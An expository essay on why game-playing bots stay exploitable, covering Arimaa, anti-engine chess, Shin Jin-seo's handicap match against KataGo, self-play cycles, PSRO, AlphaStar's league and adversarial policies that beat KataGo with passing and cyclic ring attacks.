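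### Eleven years of Arimaa

Arimaa's players had much longer to study their opponents. The computer engineer Omar Syed invented this board game after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It is played with a chess set, and Syed meant it to be hard for computers. According to the official Arimaa page, a prize of at least $10,000 was available from 2004 for a program that could beat three selected human players in a match. The program had to run on ordinary hardware and play at least three games against each person.

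The Arimaa match procedure let people study a program before playing against it. In 2015, the top two programs in the computer championship competed for a place in the match, partly through public screening games against human players. The rules barred developers from modifying a submitted program by hand, so what people learned about it in screening still held when the match began. The organisers later made the championship programs available in the public gameroom, where anyone could practise against them. Players used the term "bot bashing" for learning a program's recurring mistakes and then beating it repeatedly, often to raise their own rating.

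Humans won every Challenge from 2004 to 2014, taking 82 of the 97 games. The programs were weaker players, so the freezing of the programs and the public screening do not fully explain the result. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu attributes this weakness to the number of legal moves, which averages about 17,000 per turn and makes searching ahead take a great deal of computation, while the pieces move slowly enough for people to plan. Good play also depends on long-term judgement, which was difficult to program.

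Human results against the Arimaa program Bomb are a rough test of how much familiarity with an opponent helps. David Fotland stopped work on Bomb after 2005, but it remained the computer champion through 2008, so people had years to get used to an opponent that was no longer improving. Humans won the 2005 Challenge 7–1 and the next three by a combined 25–2. This fits with players learning Bomb's habits, but they had already won 8–0 in 2004, which left little room for improvement, and they were getting better at Arimaa generally.

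In 2015, Wu's program Sharp won 28 of its 30 screening games and then beat the three defenders 7–2. As in earlier years, the humans could study a frozen program, with about a month between the end of the computer championship and the end of the match. But Sharp had gained about 400 Elo points on its older versions in a year, equivalent to odds of 10 to 1. Wu thinks the result probably needed some luck as well. A month of access did not make up for the program's greater strength, at least for those three players.

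### Anti-computer chess

Chess players once shared advice for beating programs, and much of it applied to a whole generation of them. *Weaknesses of Chess Computers* recommends blocked pawn structures, which keep the pieces apart and so reduce the risk of a tactical blunder. Programs of that period calculated short sequences very accurately but could not look far enough ahead to see a slow attack. The advice was therefore to close the position and slowly gain space near the computer's king.

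Strong players used this approach with some success. In 2002, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with the program Fritz, winning two of the early games by playing conservatively for long-term advantages. As late as 2007, Hikaru Nakamura beat Crafty, a strong program on the Internet Chess Club. *Hikaru's Anti-Engine Strategy*, by AdviceCabinet, uses that game to show how early programs mishandled closed positions.

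Such advice was unusually easy to share because it concerned how programs searched rather than the quirks of one release. It lost most of its value as programs became stronger, although some of their weaknesses remained. *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* describes positions in which modern programs still overrate extra pieces that cannot get through a closed defence. But a human opponent first has to reach such a position without being beaten, which is extremely difficult against a current program, so programs can have weaknesses for decades without losing to people because of them.

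### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. KataGo is far stronger than any human in an even game, so Shin may have won by working out how the bot plays, but the match conditions make that hard to judge.

Shin started each game with two extra stones on the board. He had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the deciding game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Less time means fewer visits, which weakens KataGo's play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the handicap and time limits as an attempt to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

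Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). For the second, he changed his approach and chose an opening with a long, established sequence of moves, which settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by four and a half points after nearly five hours, though he said afterwards that at one stage he had thought he was losing. Before the third game, he said he would avoid fights and hold on to secure territory. KataGo opened differently from the first two games, so Shin could not replay the second game, but he won again, by eleven and a half points.

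Shin lost, changed his plan and then won twice, which is what one would expect if he was learning to beat a fixed opponent, but is also quite likely to happen by chance. If each game was an even contest, he had a one in two chance of winning the match without learning anything. Even if his chance in each game was only one in five, he would have won at least two of the three about 10 per cent of the time.

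Shin's plan was also not specific to KataGo. At the start of the third game, he was ahead by an estimated 18.5 points, with a 99 per cent chance of winning. A player with a large lead over a stronger opponent has good reason to keep the game simple, whoever the opponent is. 羊城晚报 notes that top players generally avoid fights with Go programs, because a program that starts a fight has almost certainly found a good continuation already. Shin's strategy would also do very well against ordinary players, whereas Wang and colleagues require a genuine exploit to do poorly against them. The attack they trained beat KataGo with moves that, according to *KataGo*, even a middling human could counter.

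Shin's result, like Niemeijer's score against Ataraxos, gives no useful lower bound on exploitability. Shin won two of the three games, and perfect play with a two-stone head start would almost certainly have won them all. The match is strong evidence of Shin's skill, since professionals had generally done badly against KataGo with the same two stones, but it is very weak evidence that people can tune their play to a particular bot.

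### Habits, effort and difficulty

A fixed bot is more vulnerable than a human champion to opponents who study its habits. Professional players in most games also prepare for particular rivals, but people usually react when a trick works on them. OpenAI describes a game in which its semi-professional tester surprised Arteezy with a strategy learned from the bot. Arteezy was winning anyway, and he recognised the strategy because another professional had used it against him once before. A fixed bot doesn't remember earlier games, so the same surprise works on it every time. Unlike a champion's bad habit, which helps opponents beat one person, a weakness in a released bot is present in every copy, so everyone who owns the game can exploit it.

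There is more force in the objection that few players bother to search. Most people who play against a bot want an entertaining game, and would not spend an evening luring soldiers around a map. If only 1 per cent of the 20,000 public games are real attempts to find an exploit, the chance of a discovery falls from 86 to 2 per cent. An obscure bot with a few hundred casual players may never meet anyone who tries. (Players who don't know they are facing a bot have even less reason to.)

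A few persistent players can be enough to find a bot's weakness. Twenty enthusiasts who play 1,000 games each search as well as 20,000 players who play one game each, and probably better, because they remember what they have tried. One person played against OpenAI Five for nearly 30 hours during the single weekend it was available. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a chess player set out to beat a public bot that starts without one of its knights. After succeeding, the player swore never to face it again, but returned and used an old gambit to beat the version missing the other knight. The bot follows normal opening theory, so the player could steer the game into a prepared line. The player did this unpaid and published the method. Famous bots attract such people, and a cash prize attracts more.

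An exploit may also be too hard for people to carry out. Exploitability, by definition, does not account for this, since a best response can require perfect timing or a memory for millions of positions. The exploits of the 2017 Dota bot varied widely in difficulty. One required a quick series of spells that only very good players could land. Another began with buying two particular items, which takes no skill, although the player still had to use the early lead well. A developer who cares about losses to human players should ask how many people could use an exploit as well as whether one exists. Difficulty gives much less protection in games where opponents may run their own programs, because one person can write or train a program that does the hard part and share it with everyone else.

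## Why design and training leave strategies uncovered

The argument's third premise is that in rich games, every practical bot loses to some strategy. Checkers and limit hold'em are exceptions, because researchers could account for every reply an opponent might make. In larger games, a bot's strategy comes either from a designer's list of expected situations or from training games, and both cover only a small part of what opponents could do.

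### Rules for the approaches a designer expects

Before DeepMind's AlphaStar, most StarCraft bots combined hand-written rules with techniques such as search. None of them had defeated a professional, according to Vinyals and colleagues. The designer of such a bot lists the approaches an opponent might take and writes a response to each. Even if every response is right, the designer may have left some approaches off the list.

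Suppose a designer works out that the safe mixture for the three-opening game is to play Rush a quarter of the time, Expand a quarter and Defend half. Players then discover a fourth opening, Trick, which beats Rush and Defend by one point and loses to Expand by one.

| | Opponent: Rush | Opponent: Expand | Opponent: Defend | Opponent: Trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 0 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Expand** | −2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
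| **Defend** | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Trick** | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

An opponent who always plays Trick against this bot averages

1/4 − 1/4 + 1/2 = 1/2

The designer correctly calculated that the bot was perfectly safe against three replies, but the real game has a fourth, and against it the bot loses half a point a game. The bot would lose only a third of a point if it chose among its three openings with equal chances.

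The new safe strategy is to play Rush a quarter of the time, Expand a quarter and Trick half. It never plays Defend, because Trick does at least as well as Defend against every opening and better against two. A bot that plays all four openings equally often still loses a quarter of a point a game to Trick. Overlooking one option can therefore also make the bot's answers to familiar openings wrong.

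Adding search to hand-written rules does not remove the problem. *The Prismata AI* (Churchill, 2014) describes a bot for Prismata, a strategy game in which a single turn can offer millions of possible moves. Hand-written routines produce options for each part of the turn, such as blocking an attack with the smallest losses, and the search compares only 10 to 40 combinations of these options. Churchill accepts that the bot may miss the best move. More searching will not find a good reply to an opponent's plan if none of the routines produces one.

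### The Chick parabola

Players of commercial games can lose interest when they find such gaps. In 2009, the games journalist Tom Chick described finding the strategy game Empire: Total War confusing at first, then enjoying it more as he learned how it worked. He lost interest when he noticed how badly the computer played, because "mastering the system is where the challenge ends". Johnson (2010), in *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, reports that players call this rise and fall in enjoyment the Chick parabola.

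The computer struggled partly because it could not coordinate its armies and ships well enough to invade by sea. Johnson, a designer of Civilization IV, points out that this weakness affects much of the game. A player who knows about it may leave the coast undefended and worry less about enemies overseas. Designers can also remove such a weakness by changing the game. In Rise of Nations, soldiers who reach the shore turn into boats, so the computer never has to organise transport ships.

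Designers can reasonably reply to complaints about weak bots that most of them are supposed to lose. Churchill quotes Max Dyckhoff, who programmed opponents for the Halo series, as saying that the aim is to make them "do things that engage the player and make them have fun". Churchill made Prismata's easier opponents by switching off some of the routines that help the strongest one play well. The easy bot buys too few defensive units, so attacks usually work, which is what a beginner needs.

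High exploitability is not a defect in a bot that is meant to lose, but this reply does not address Chick's complaint. He wanted the game to become more interesting once he understood it, which cannot happen if the same plan beats the bot every time. The reply also does not count against the third premise, because some strategy certainly beats a bot that is meant to lose.

### What self-play visits

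Self-play removes the need for designers to list the strategies a program should handle. But each round of training rewards the program for getting better at beating its current version, which doesn't necessarily make it better against every opponent.

In the three-opening game, a program that starts with Rush learns to play Defend, the best reply to Rush. The next version learns Expand, which beats Defend, and the one after returns to Rush. Each version beats the one before, but the program ends up no safer than when it started. Real training changes the probability of each opening more gradually, but the probabilities can still cycle around the safe mixture without settling on it.

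Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace this to an assumption built into self-play, that a program which beats its latest version will also beat the earlier ones. They prove that any game of this kind splits into a part that follows a ranking and a part that goes in circles:

result(A, B) = rating(A) − rating(B) + cycle(A, B)

An opening's rating is its average result against all three openings, weighted equally. Rush has a rating of 1/3, Defend 0 and Expand −1/3. Based on ratings alone, Rush should beat Expand by 2/3 of a point, and the cycle adds the other 4/3 of its two-point win. Rush should also beat Defend by 1/3, but the cycle subtracts 4/3, so Rush loses by a point. Self-play works well when differences in rating are large compared with the cycle, but here the cycle is larger in every pairing.

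Self-play can also miss strategies altogether. In the four-opening game, Defend and Trick are equally good replies to Rush. If the program happens to learn Defend, its next version can beat that with Expand, and the version after that can return to Rush. The program may repeat this cycle indefinitely without trying Trick or learning to counter it.

In real games, a good strategy can also be hard to learn. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training steers it back to ground units. Aircraft help it win only after a long series of correct decisions, which a program is very unlikely to make by chance. Because it trains against a copy of itself, it also gets no practice against aircraft.

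Forgetting occurred in the AlphaStar experiments. Vinyals and colleagues recorded each program's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaged this figure over training. The average was 46 per cent for plain self-play and 71 per cent for a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. The two programs had almost the same Elo ratings, 1,519 and 1,540, so an ordinary strength test would hardly have distinguished them.

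### Whether cycles fade as players improve

Self-play would be safer if strong strategies rarely formed cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that they rarely do in the games people play for enjoyment. They compare such a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because players of moderate skill can choose among many styles with different strengths and weaknesses. It narrows towards the tip of the handle because results at the highest level depend mostly on skill.

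They prove that the wide part exists with an artificial construction. Two Go programs each use half of the board to signal an identity number about 1,000 binary digits long. Both then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other one resigns. A suitable look-up table produces a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. The programs in this cycle are very weak, so the proof doesn't show whether strong programs also form long cycles.

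The evidence about strong play comes from tournaments. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs per game by varying how far ahead each one searched and its random choices. In small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board, cycles were most common among programs of middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, finds a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games between people on a public website.

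Samples like these cannot settle the matter, as Balduzzi and colleagues explain. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would think rock was a bad choice until they saw scissors. A strategy that looks inferior may likewise be part of a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10<sup>567</sup> strategies that behave differently. None of the programs in the Czarnecki tournaments had trained to beat a particular opponent.

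Even if the spinning top is accurate, a strong bot can lose to a weak strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues first describe a simplified game in which every strategy at one level beats every strategy below it. Real games are less orderly, so the researchers group strategies by finding an equilibrium, removing the strategies it uses, and repeating this with the rest. In the four-opening game, the top group is Rush, Expand and Trick, and Defend is alone at the bottom. The right mixture of the top three beats Defend by half a point a game, but a bot that always plays Rush is in the top group and loses to Defend every time. KataGo's loss to an attack that even a middling human could counter fits this pattern.

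The two papers therefore conflict less than they may seem to. If cycles become rarer as skill increases, self-play can produce very strong bots without much help, as it has in several games. But an exploiter needs only one strategy that beats the bot, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can find very weak strategies that happen to beat the current opponent. For this reason, they suggest that cycles may cause more trouble for learning programs than for people.

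Their experiments also suggest a remedy, which is to train against a large enough population of strategies. At each step, they replaced the oldest strategy in the population with one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but above a certain size, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. For a large game, the required size is hard to work out without searching the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

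### Training against a growing collection

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, keeps every earlier version and trains the next one against their average. In the three-opening game, a program that starts with Rush then plays Defend three times, Expand twice and Rush twice. If it changes opening whenever two replies are equally good, it then repeats a cycle of four Defends, two Expands and two Rushes, which matches the proportions of the safe mixture. The exploitability of the average after n rounds is exactly 1/n, so it is 0.01 after a hundred rounds.

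The method would also find Trick. After one round of Rush and one of Defend, Trick averages a full point against the program's history and Defend only half a point, so the two are no longer tied. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the versions approaches an equilibrium, but this guarantee doesn't apply to any single version. The hundredth version still plays only one opening, and a prepared opponent beats it by at least a point a game.

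Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response, usually by training a neural network. The method has three steps, which it repeats:

1. Play the strategies collected so far against one another and record the average results in a table.
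2. Treat the table as a small game and choose a mixture of its strategies for each player.
3. Train a new strategy to do well against the other side's mixture, and add it to the collection.

Self-play and fictitious play are special cases that use different mixtures in step 2. The method is called double oracle if the mixture is an equilibrium of the small game and the new strategy is an exact best response. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of the full game.

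In the four-opening game, double oracle might start with Rush and then add Defend and Expand. The equilibrium of that collection is the designer's old mixture. The oracle then finds that Trick wins half a point against that mixture. With Trick in the collection, the method finds the new safe mixture and stops, because no reply gains anything against it.

With an approximate oracle, training might fail to find Trick, and the method would stop one round earlier. No strategy in the table would beat the mixture, although the mixture's true exploitability would be 1/2. The program would leave Trick uncovered, just as the designer who had never heard of it did. The table's entries are also estimates. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) still describes the method in terms of sampled games and approximate best responses.

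Even exact double oracle may have to add every strategy in the game before it finishes, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibria of many longer games need relatively few strategies, which would make the method more practical. Like the safety of equilibrium strategies, the method's guarantees hold only in two-player zero-sum games, as *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes.

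Lanctot and colleagues also measured how closely programs adapt to the partners they train with. They trained pairs of programs to play laser tag, then paired each with one from a separate but identical training run. The pairs' combined reward fell by 34 to 72 per cent, depending on the map. When the programs were trained with a faster, approximate version of PSRO, it fell by only 6 to 15 per cent. In a game about collecting apples, where the programs had little need to coordinate, changing partners made almost no difference.

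Their other test used Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. PSRO improved quickly and then levelled off, and a neural-network version of fictitious play eventually reached a lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because PSRO mixes complete strategies, whereas the other method learns how to mix actions at each decision, including those late in a hand. PSRO won more on average against a fixed set of weaker bots, even though it would lose more to a worst-case opponent.

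Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with several forms of PSRO in two games they chose for their strong cycles. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and tries to win the most areas. Self-play did worst of these methods when they counted only its final version. When they kept all its versions as a collection, it did slightly better in Blotto than two of the three forms of PSRO. Much of PSRO's benefit in that game may therefore come from keeping old strategies.

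### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's league for AlphaStar applied these ideas on a very large scale. It contained three kinds of program, all of which began by imitating human players:

- The three main agents, one for each of StarCraft's playable races, were the programs DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played about 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past members of the league. The remaining 15 per cent were against older main agents they could no longer beat and exploiters that had once succeeded.
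- The three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When one beat all the main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from human-like play.
- The six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could handle. They trained against all past members, and each had a 25 per cent chance of starting again whenever it added a copy of itself.

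Main agents played more often against the past opponents they found hardest to beat. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight in the draw is (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>, where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. It then plays about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of these games against them, whereas ordinary fictitious play would give each a third. The main agent therefore trains against a rare strategy that beats it more often than it would if hundreds of opponents were weighted equally.

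Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. Vinyals and colleagues tested what the exploiters contributed by training smaller leagues on one map, with both sides playing the same race.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

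Vinyals and colleagues measure exploitability by relative population performance, which compares the best mixtures that different leagues can form from their own members. It rose much more sharply than the Elo ratings suggest, which is good evidence that exploiters widen coverage. But it includes only strategies that the leagues discovered, so it cannot reveal a weakness that all of them missed.

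In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents look much like the narrow part of the spinning top, where cycles are rare, yet exploiters had still beaten some of them.

AlphaStar learned many of its strategies from human play. Its programs first trained on 971,000 recorded games, and later training penalised them for moving too far from human play and rewarded them for following openings sampled from those games. In the smaller experiments, a program trained using all of these methods had an Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for one trained without human data. Learning from human games probably protected AlphaStar better against strategies that people already used than against those nobody had tried.

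Another test had a similar limit, because it covered only strategies that someone had thought to list. Vinyals and colleagues trained opponents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as attacking early with defensive cannons, and kept these opponents out of the league. The main agents got better against them over time, which suggests that the agents' learning carried over to opponents they hadn't trained against.

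AlphaStar's league builds on fictitious play, in which the average strategy approaches an equilibrium in theory. But the league's exploiters had limited time and found only approximate best responses, and DeepMind tested single main agents against humans instead of the whole mixture of agents. Training in a similar league did not protect Ding's Street Fighter bots from exploiters, though these bots were much weaker than AlphaStar.

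### DeepNash and regularised learning

DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego bot, avoids cycles without keeping a league of opponents. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a training loop that begins with a random reference strategy. The method changes the game's rewards to penalize a player for moving away from the reference. It then trains until the strategy stops changing, makes the result the new reference, and repeats the process.

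Ordinary learning in a game like rock-paper-scissors can circle an equilibrium indefinitely. The changed rewards prevent this by adding a penalty for leaving the reference, which pulls the strategy inwards until it settles. That resting point is specific to the changed game and may not be safe in the original one, so the method has to update the reference many times. If every round reaches its exact resting point, the sequence of resting points approaches an equilibrium of the original two-player zero-sum game.

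Because Stratego has an enormous number of positions, DeepNash had to use a neural network and a limited sample of games, so it could only approximate each resting point. Its developers cite experimental evidence that it approaches an equilibrium, but nobody can calculate an exact best response to confirm this. DeepNash's losses at the 2023 world championship show that a method designed to reach an equilibrium can still produce a bot that strong humans beat fairly often, although the losses do not prove that players had found an exploit.

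### Searching for varied opponents and situations

An exploiter usually looks for one winning strategy and may keep returning to the same weakness. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best example it finds of each of many different kinds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies this to TiZero, a bot for simulated football. Its method, MADRID, groups starting positions by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in. It repeatedly alters the starting position and compares how TiZero and another program do from there. For each area and comparison program, it keeps the position where TiZero does worst relative to that program. The resulting map shows weaknesses across the pitch, including failures to deal with the offside rule. However, the search sets up these positions directly, and an opponent might not be able to reach them in a normal match.

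Searching for varied opponents on both sides is harder, because each side's results depend on which opponents it faces. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) freezes a set of opponents from one side, searches for varied ways to beat them, and then swaps sides. Its main improvement is in how it chooses which opponents to keep. It runs a tournament and groups candidates that do well and badly against the same rivals. It then keeps the best from each group, so two programs that look different but pose the same problems no longer take up two places.

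They tested several versions of the search in three simple games and then played the resulting programs against one another. In Pong, a program's score was its share of the points. The best programs won about 60 per cent of their games, but each scored zero against at least one opponent. For every opponent, though, each set contained at least one program that could draw or win.

The difference was clearer in a game where a fast cat with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile mouse. A score above 0.5 means the cat catches the mouse. With the new selection method, the best single cat scored only 0.40 against its hardest mouse, so no cat could catch every mouse. But for each mouse, the set contained a cat that could catch it, and the best cat for the hardest mouse scored 0.81. With the older method, which kept opponents according to how their play looked, the best cat for the hardest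 mouse scored 0.47, so that mouse escaped every cat.

These programs were very small neural networks playing simple games, and stronger ones might have fewer weaknesses. Still, a search can find a counter to every opponent in a tournament without finding one program that counters them all. To use these counters together, a bot would have to recognise which opponent it was facing or choose among its programs at random with the right probabilities. Even then, it could lose to a strategy the search had not found.

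## How weak play beats superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested whether the gaps that training leaves in a bot's strategy stop mattering once the bot is strong enough. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was then the strongest Go program available to the public, and they found two ways to beat it by playing Go badly.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo's network without any search plays about as well as a top-100 European player. It becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move, and at 512 visits its Elo rating would be around 4,500, over 600 points above the best human's. These estimates rely heavily on games between programs. They also assume that results at the top level follow a single ranking, and the experiment found a large exception to that assumption.

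### Training an exploiter against a frozen KataGo

The exploiter could only place stones or pass, like any other player. For training and planning, it could also query a frozen copy of KataGo, but it could not see the network's weights.

Wang and colleagues trained their exploiter through games against KataGo instead of self-play. They trained it only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

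They also changed how the exploiter searched. A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. The exploiter instead used a copy of KataGo's network to choose the opponent's moves, so it could plan to exploit mistakes peculiar to KataGo. This version treated KataGo as if it did not search. A more accurate version repeated KataGo's whole search at each of the opponent's turns, but that multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers used it mainly for comparison.

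The exploiter's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers against KataGo's 40, and it began by playing at random. Such a player loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained it against early versions of KataGo that the developers had published, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the exploiter won more than half its games. For the second attack, they then increased the latest version's search in steps, from 1 visit to 131,072. For most of these steps, the exploiter had to win three quarters of its games before moving on.

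### The passing attack

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other.

The first exploiter takes one corner and leaves KataGo the rest of the board, where it scatters a few weak stones. KataGo could easily capture them. Instead it passes, the exploiter passes too, and the game is over. All the games used Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard rules for Go programs, with small modifications. As FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, the exploiter then scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for territory that still has enemy stones in it. (FAR AI is a research organisation in Berkeley where several of the researchers worked.)

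This exploiter won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

Some Go players were not impressed. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), one wrote that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". Human players agree at the end of a game which stones could not have survived and remove them, and on that basis KataGo had won easily. A commenter on *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* raised the same objection, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

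Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had met these rules in training at least as often as any others. They had also configured KataGo to play by these rules and switched off its options for human-style endings. The losses are therefore genuine, but they show little about how KataGo plays in the middle of a game. Search also protected KataGo. The first version of the research, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), reported a win rate above 80 per cent against a nearly superhuman KataGo. When the researchers repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 search visits per move.

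### The cyclic attack

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still cost it the game. The first exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A new exploiter, trained against this version, found a weakness unrelated to passing.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

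The attack starts with a small group of the exploiter's stones in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring. The exploiter loosely surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties. KataGo usually has time to save the ring but plays elsewhere, often estimating its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until one move before the capture. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game.

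Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player (6 dan), analysed a typical game for FAR AI. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent by move 9 because the exploiter had played poorly from the start. At move 20 the exploiter began a small group that any good player would have considered dead. From move 74 it used that group to help surround a ring of KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

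The exploiter used 600 visits a move in all the games below. The last column is the exploiter's win rate minus the value of the game, 50 per cent. This gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which cannot exceed 0.50.

| KataGo's search | Games | Exploiter's win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% | 0.46 |
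| 4,096 visits (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.47 |
| 1 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 10 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 72% | 0.22 |

The last two rows are less precise because they come from only 50 games each. The true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 83 per cent. Even so, the exploiter won most of its games against a program that would need over an hour per move on a good home computer.

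Searching more helps KataGo. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the exploiter had adapted to stronger opponents by setting traps that took longer to close. Against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 moves against the weaker setting. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

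The second exploiter took far more computation to train than the first. It used 14 per cent as much as KataGo's own training, or about six years on one of these graphics processors. A version with roughly half that training already won 94 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. The researchers also tried simple scripts, such as playing at random around the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, but these hardly ever beat the patched program, so odd play alone would not have been enough.

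### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

The most likely explanation comes from David Wu, who created KataGo. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer can pass information about a point on the board only to the points right next to it. Wu compares this to a game of telephone in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the research.

Such a network can count a long group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. If a total of three reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network passes four on to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree, because each liberty enters a given total only once. In a closed ring, a total can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

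To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Wu thinks that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play would have given KataGo little practice at this.

There is good evidence that the closed ring causes the mistake. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone in one position, which broke the ring but left the best move the same and changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo then judged the position completely differently. Changing the stone mostly affected a few of the 256 channels in one layer of the network, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

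It is less certain that the network counts liberties twice. The explainer questions whether this is the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that the faulty method should work on those problems because they contain no large ring. He is more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation. When RobertJasiek asked in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* how anyone could know what the network had learned, Wu agreed that "it's not proven".

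### Other programs, and people without a computer

If the weakness comes from the type of network and the rarity of rings, other Go programs should share it. Wang and colleagues tested their exploiter on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training, while its search still predicted KataGo's moves. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent).

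These win rates are low but far higher than the exploiter's general ability would suggest. Tony Wang, the study's first author, points out that someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players in the world. Wu had also tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by hand in 2020 or 2021 and found that both misjudged rings in the same way as KataGo. The exploiter probably did worse against them because it had learned to set up rings against KataGo's particular habits.

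People can adapt better. Pelrine studied the exploiter's games and then played the attack himself, without computer help during the games. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

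In another game, Pelrine let JBXKata005 start with nine extra stones and still won. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. When Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in 2026, he was the one who started with extra stones, and he had two. Shin faced a later KataGo that its developers had trained on ring positions, but the contrast still shows how little Pelrine's win depended on being the stronger player.

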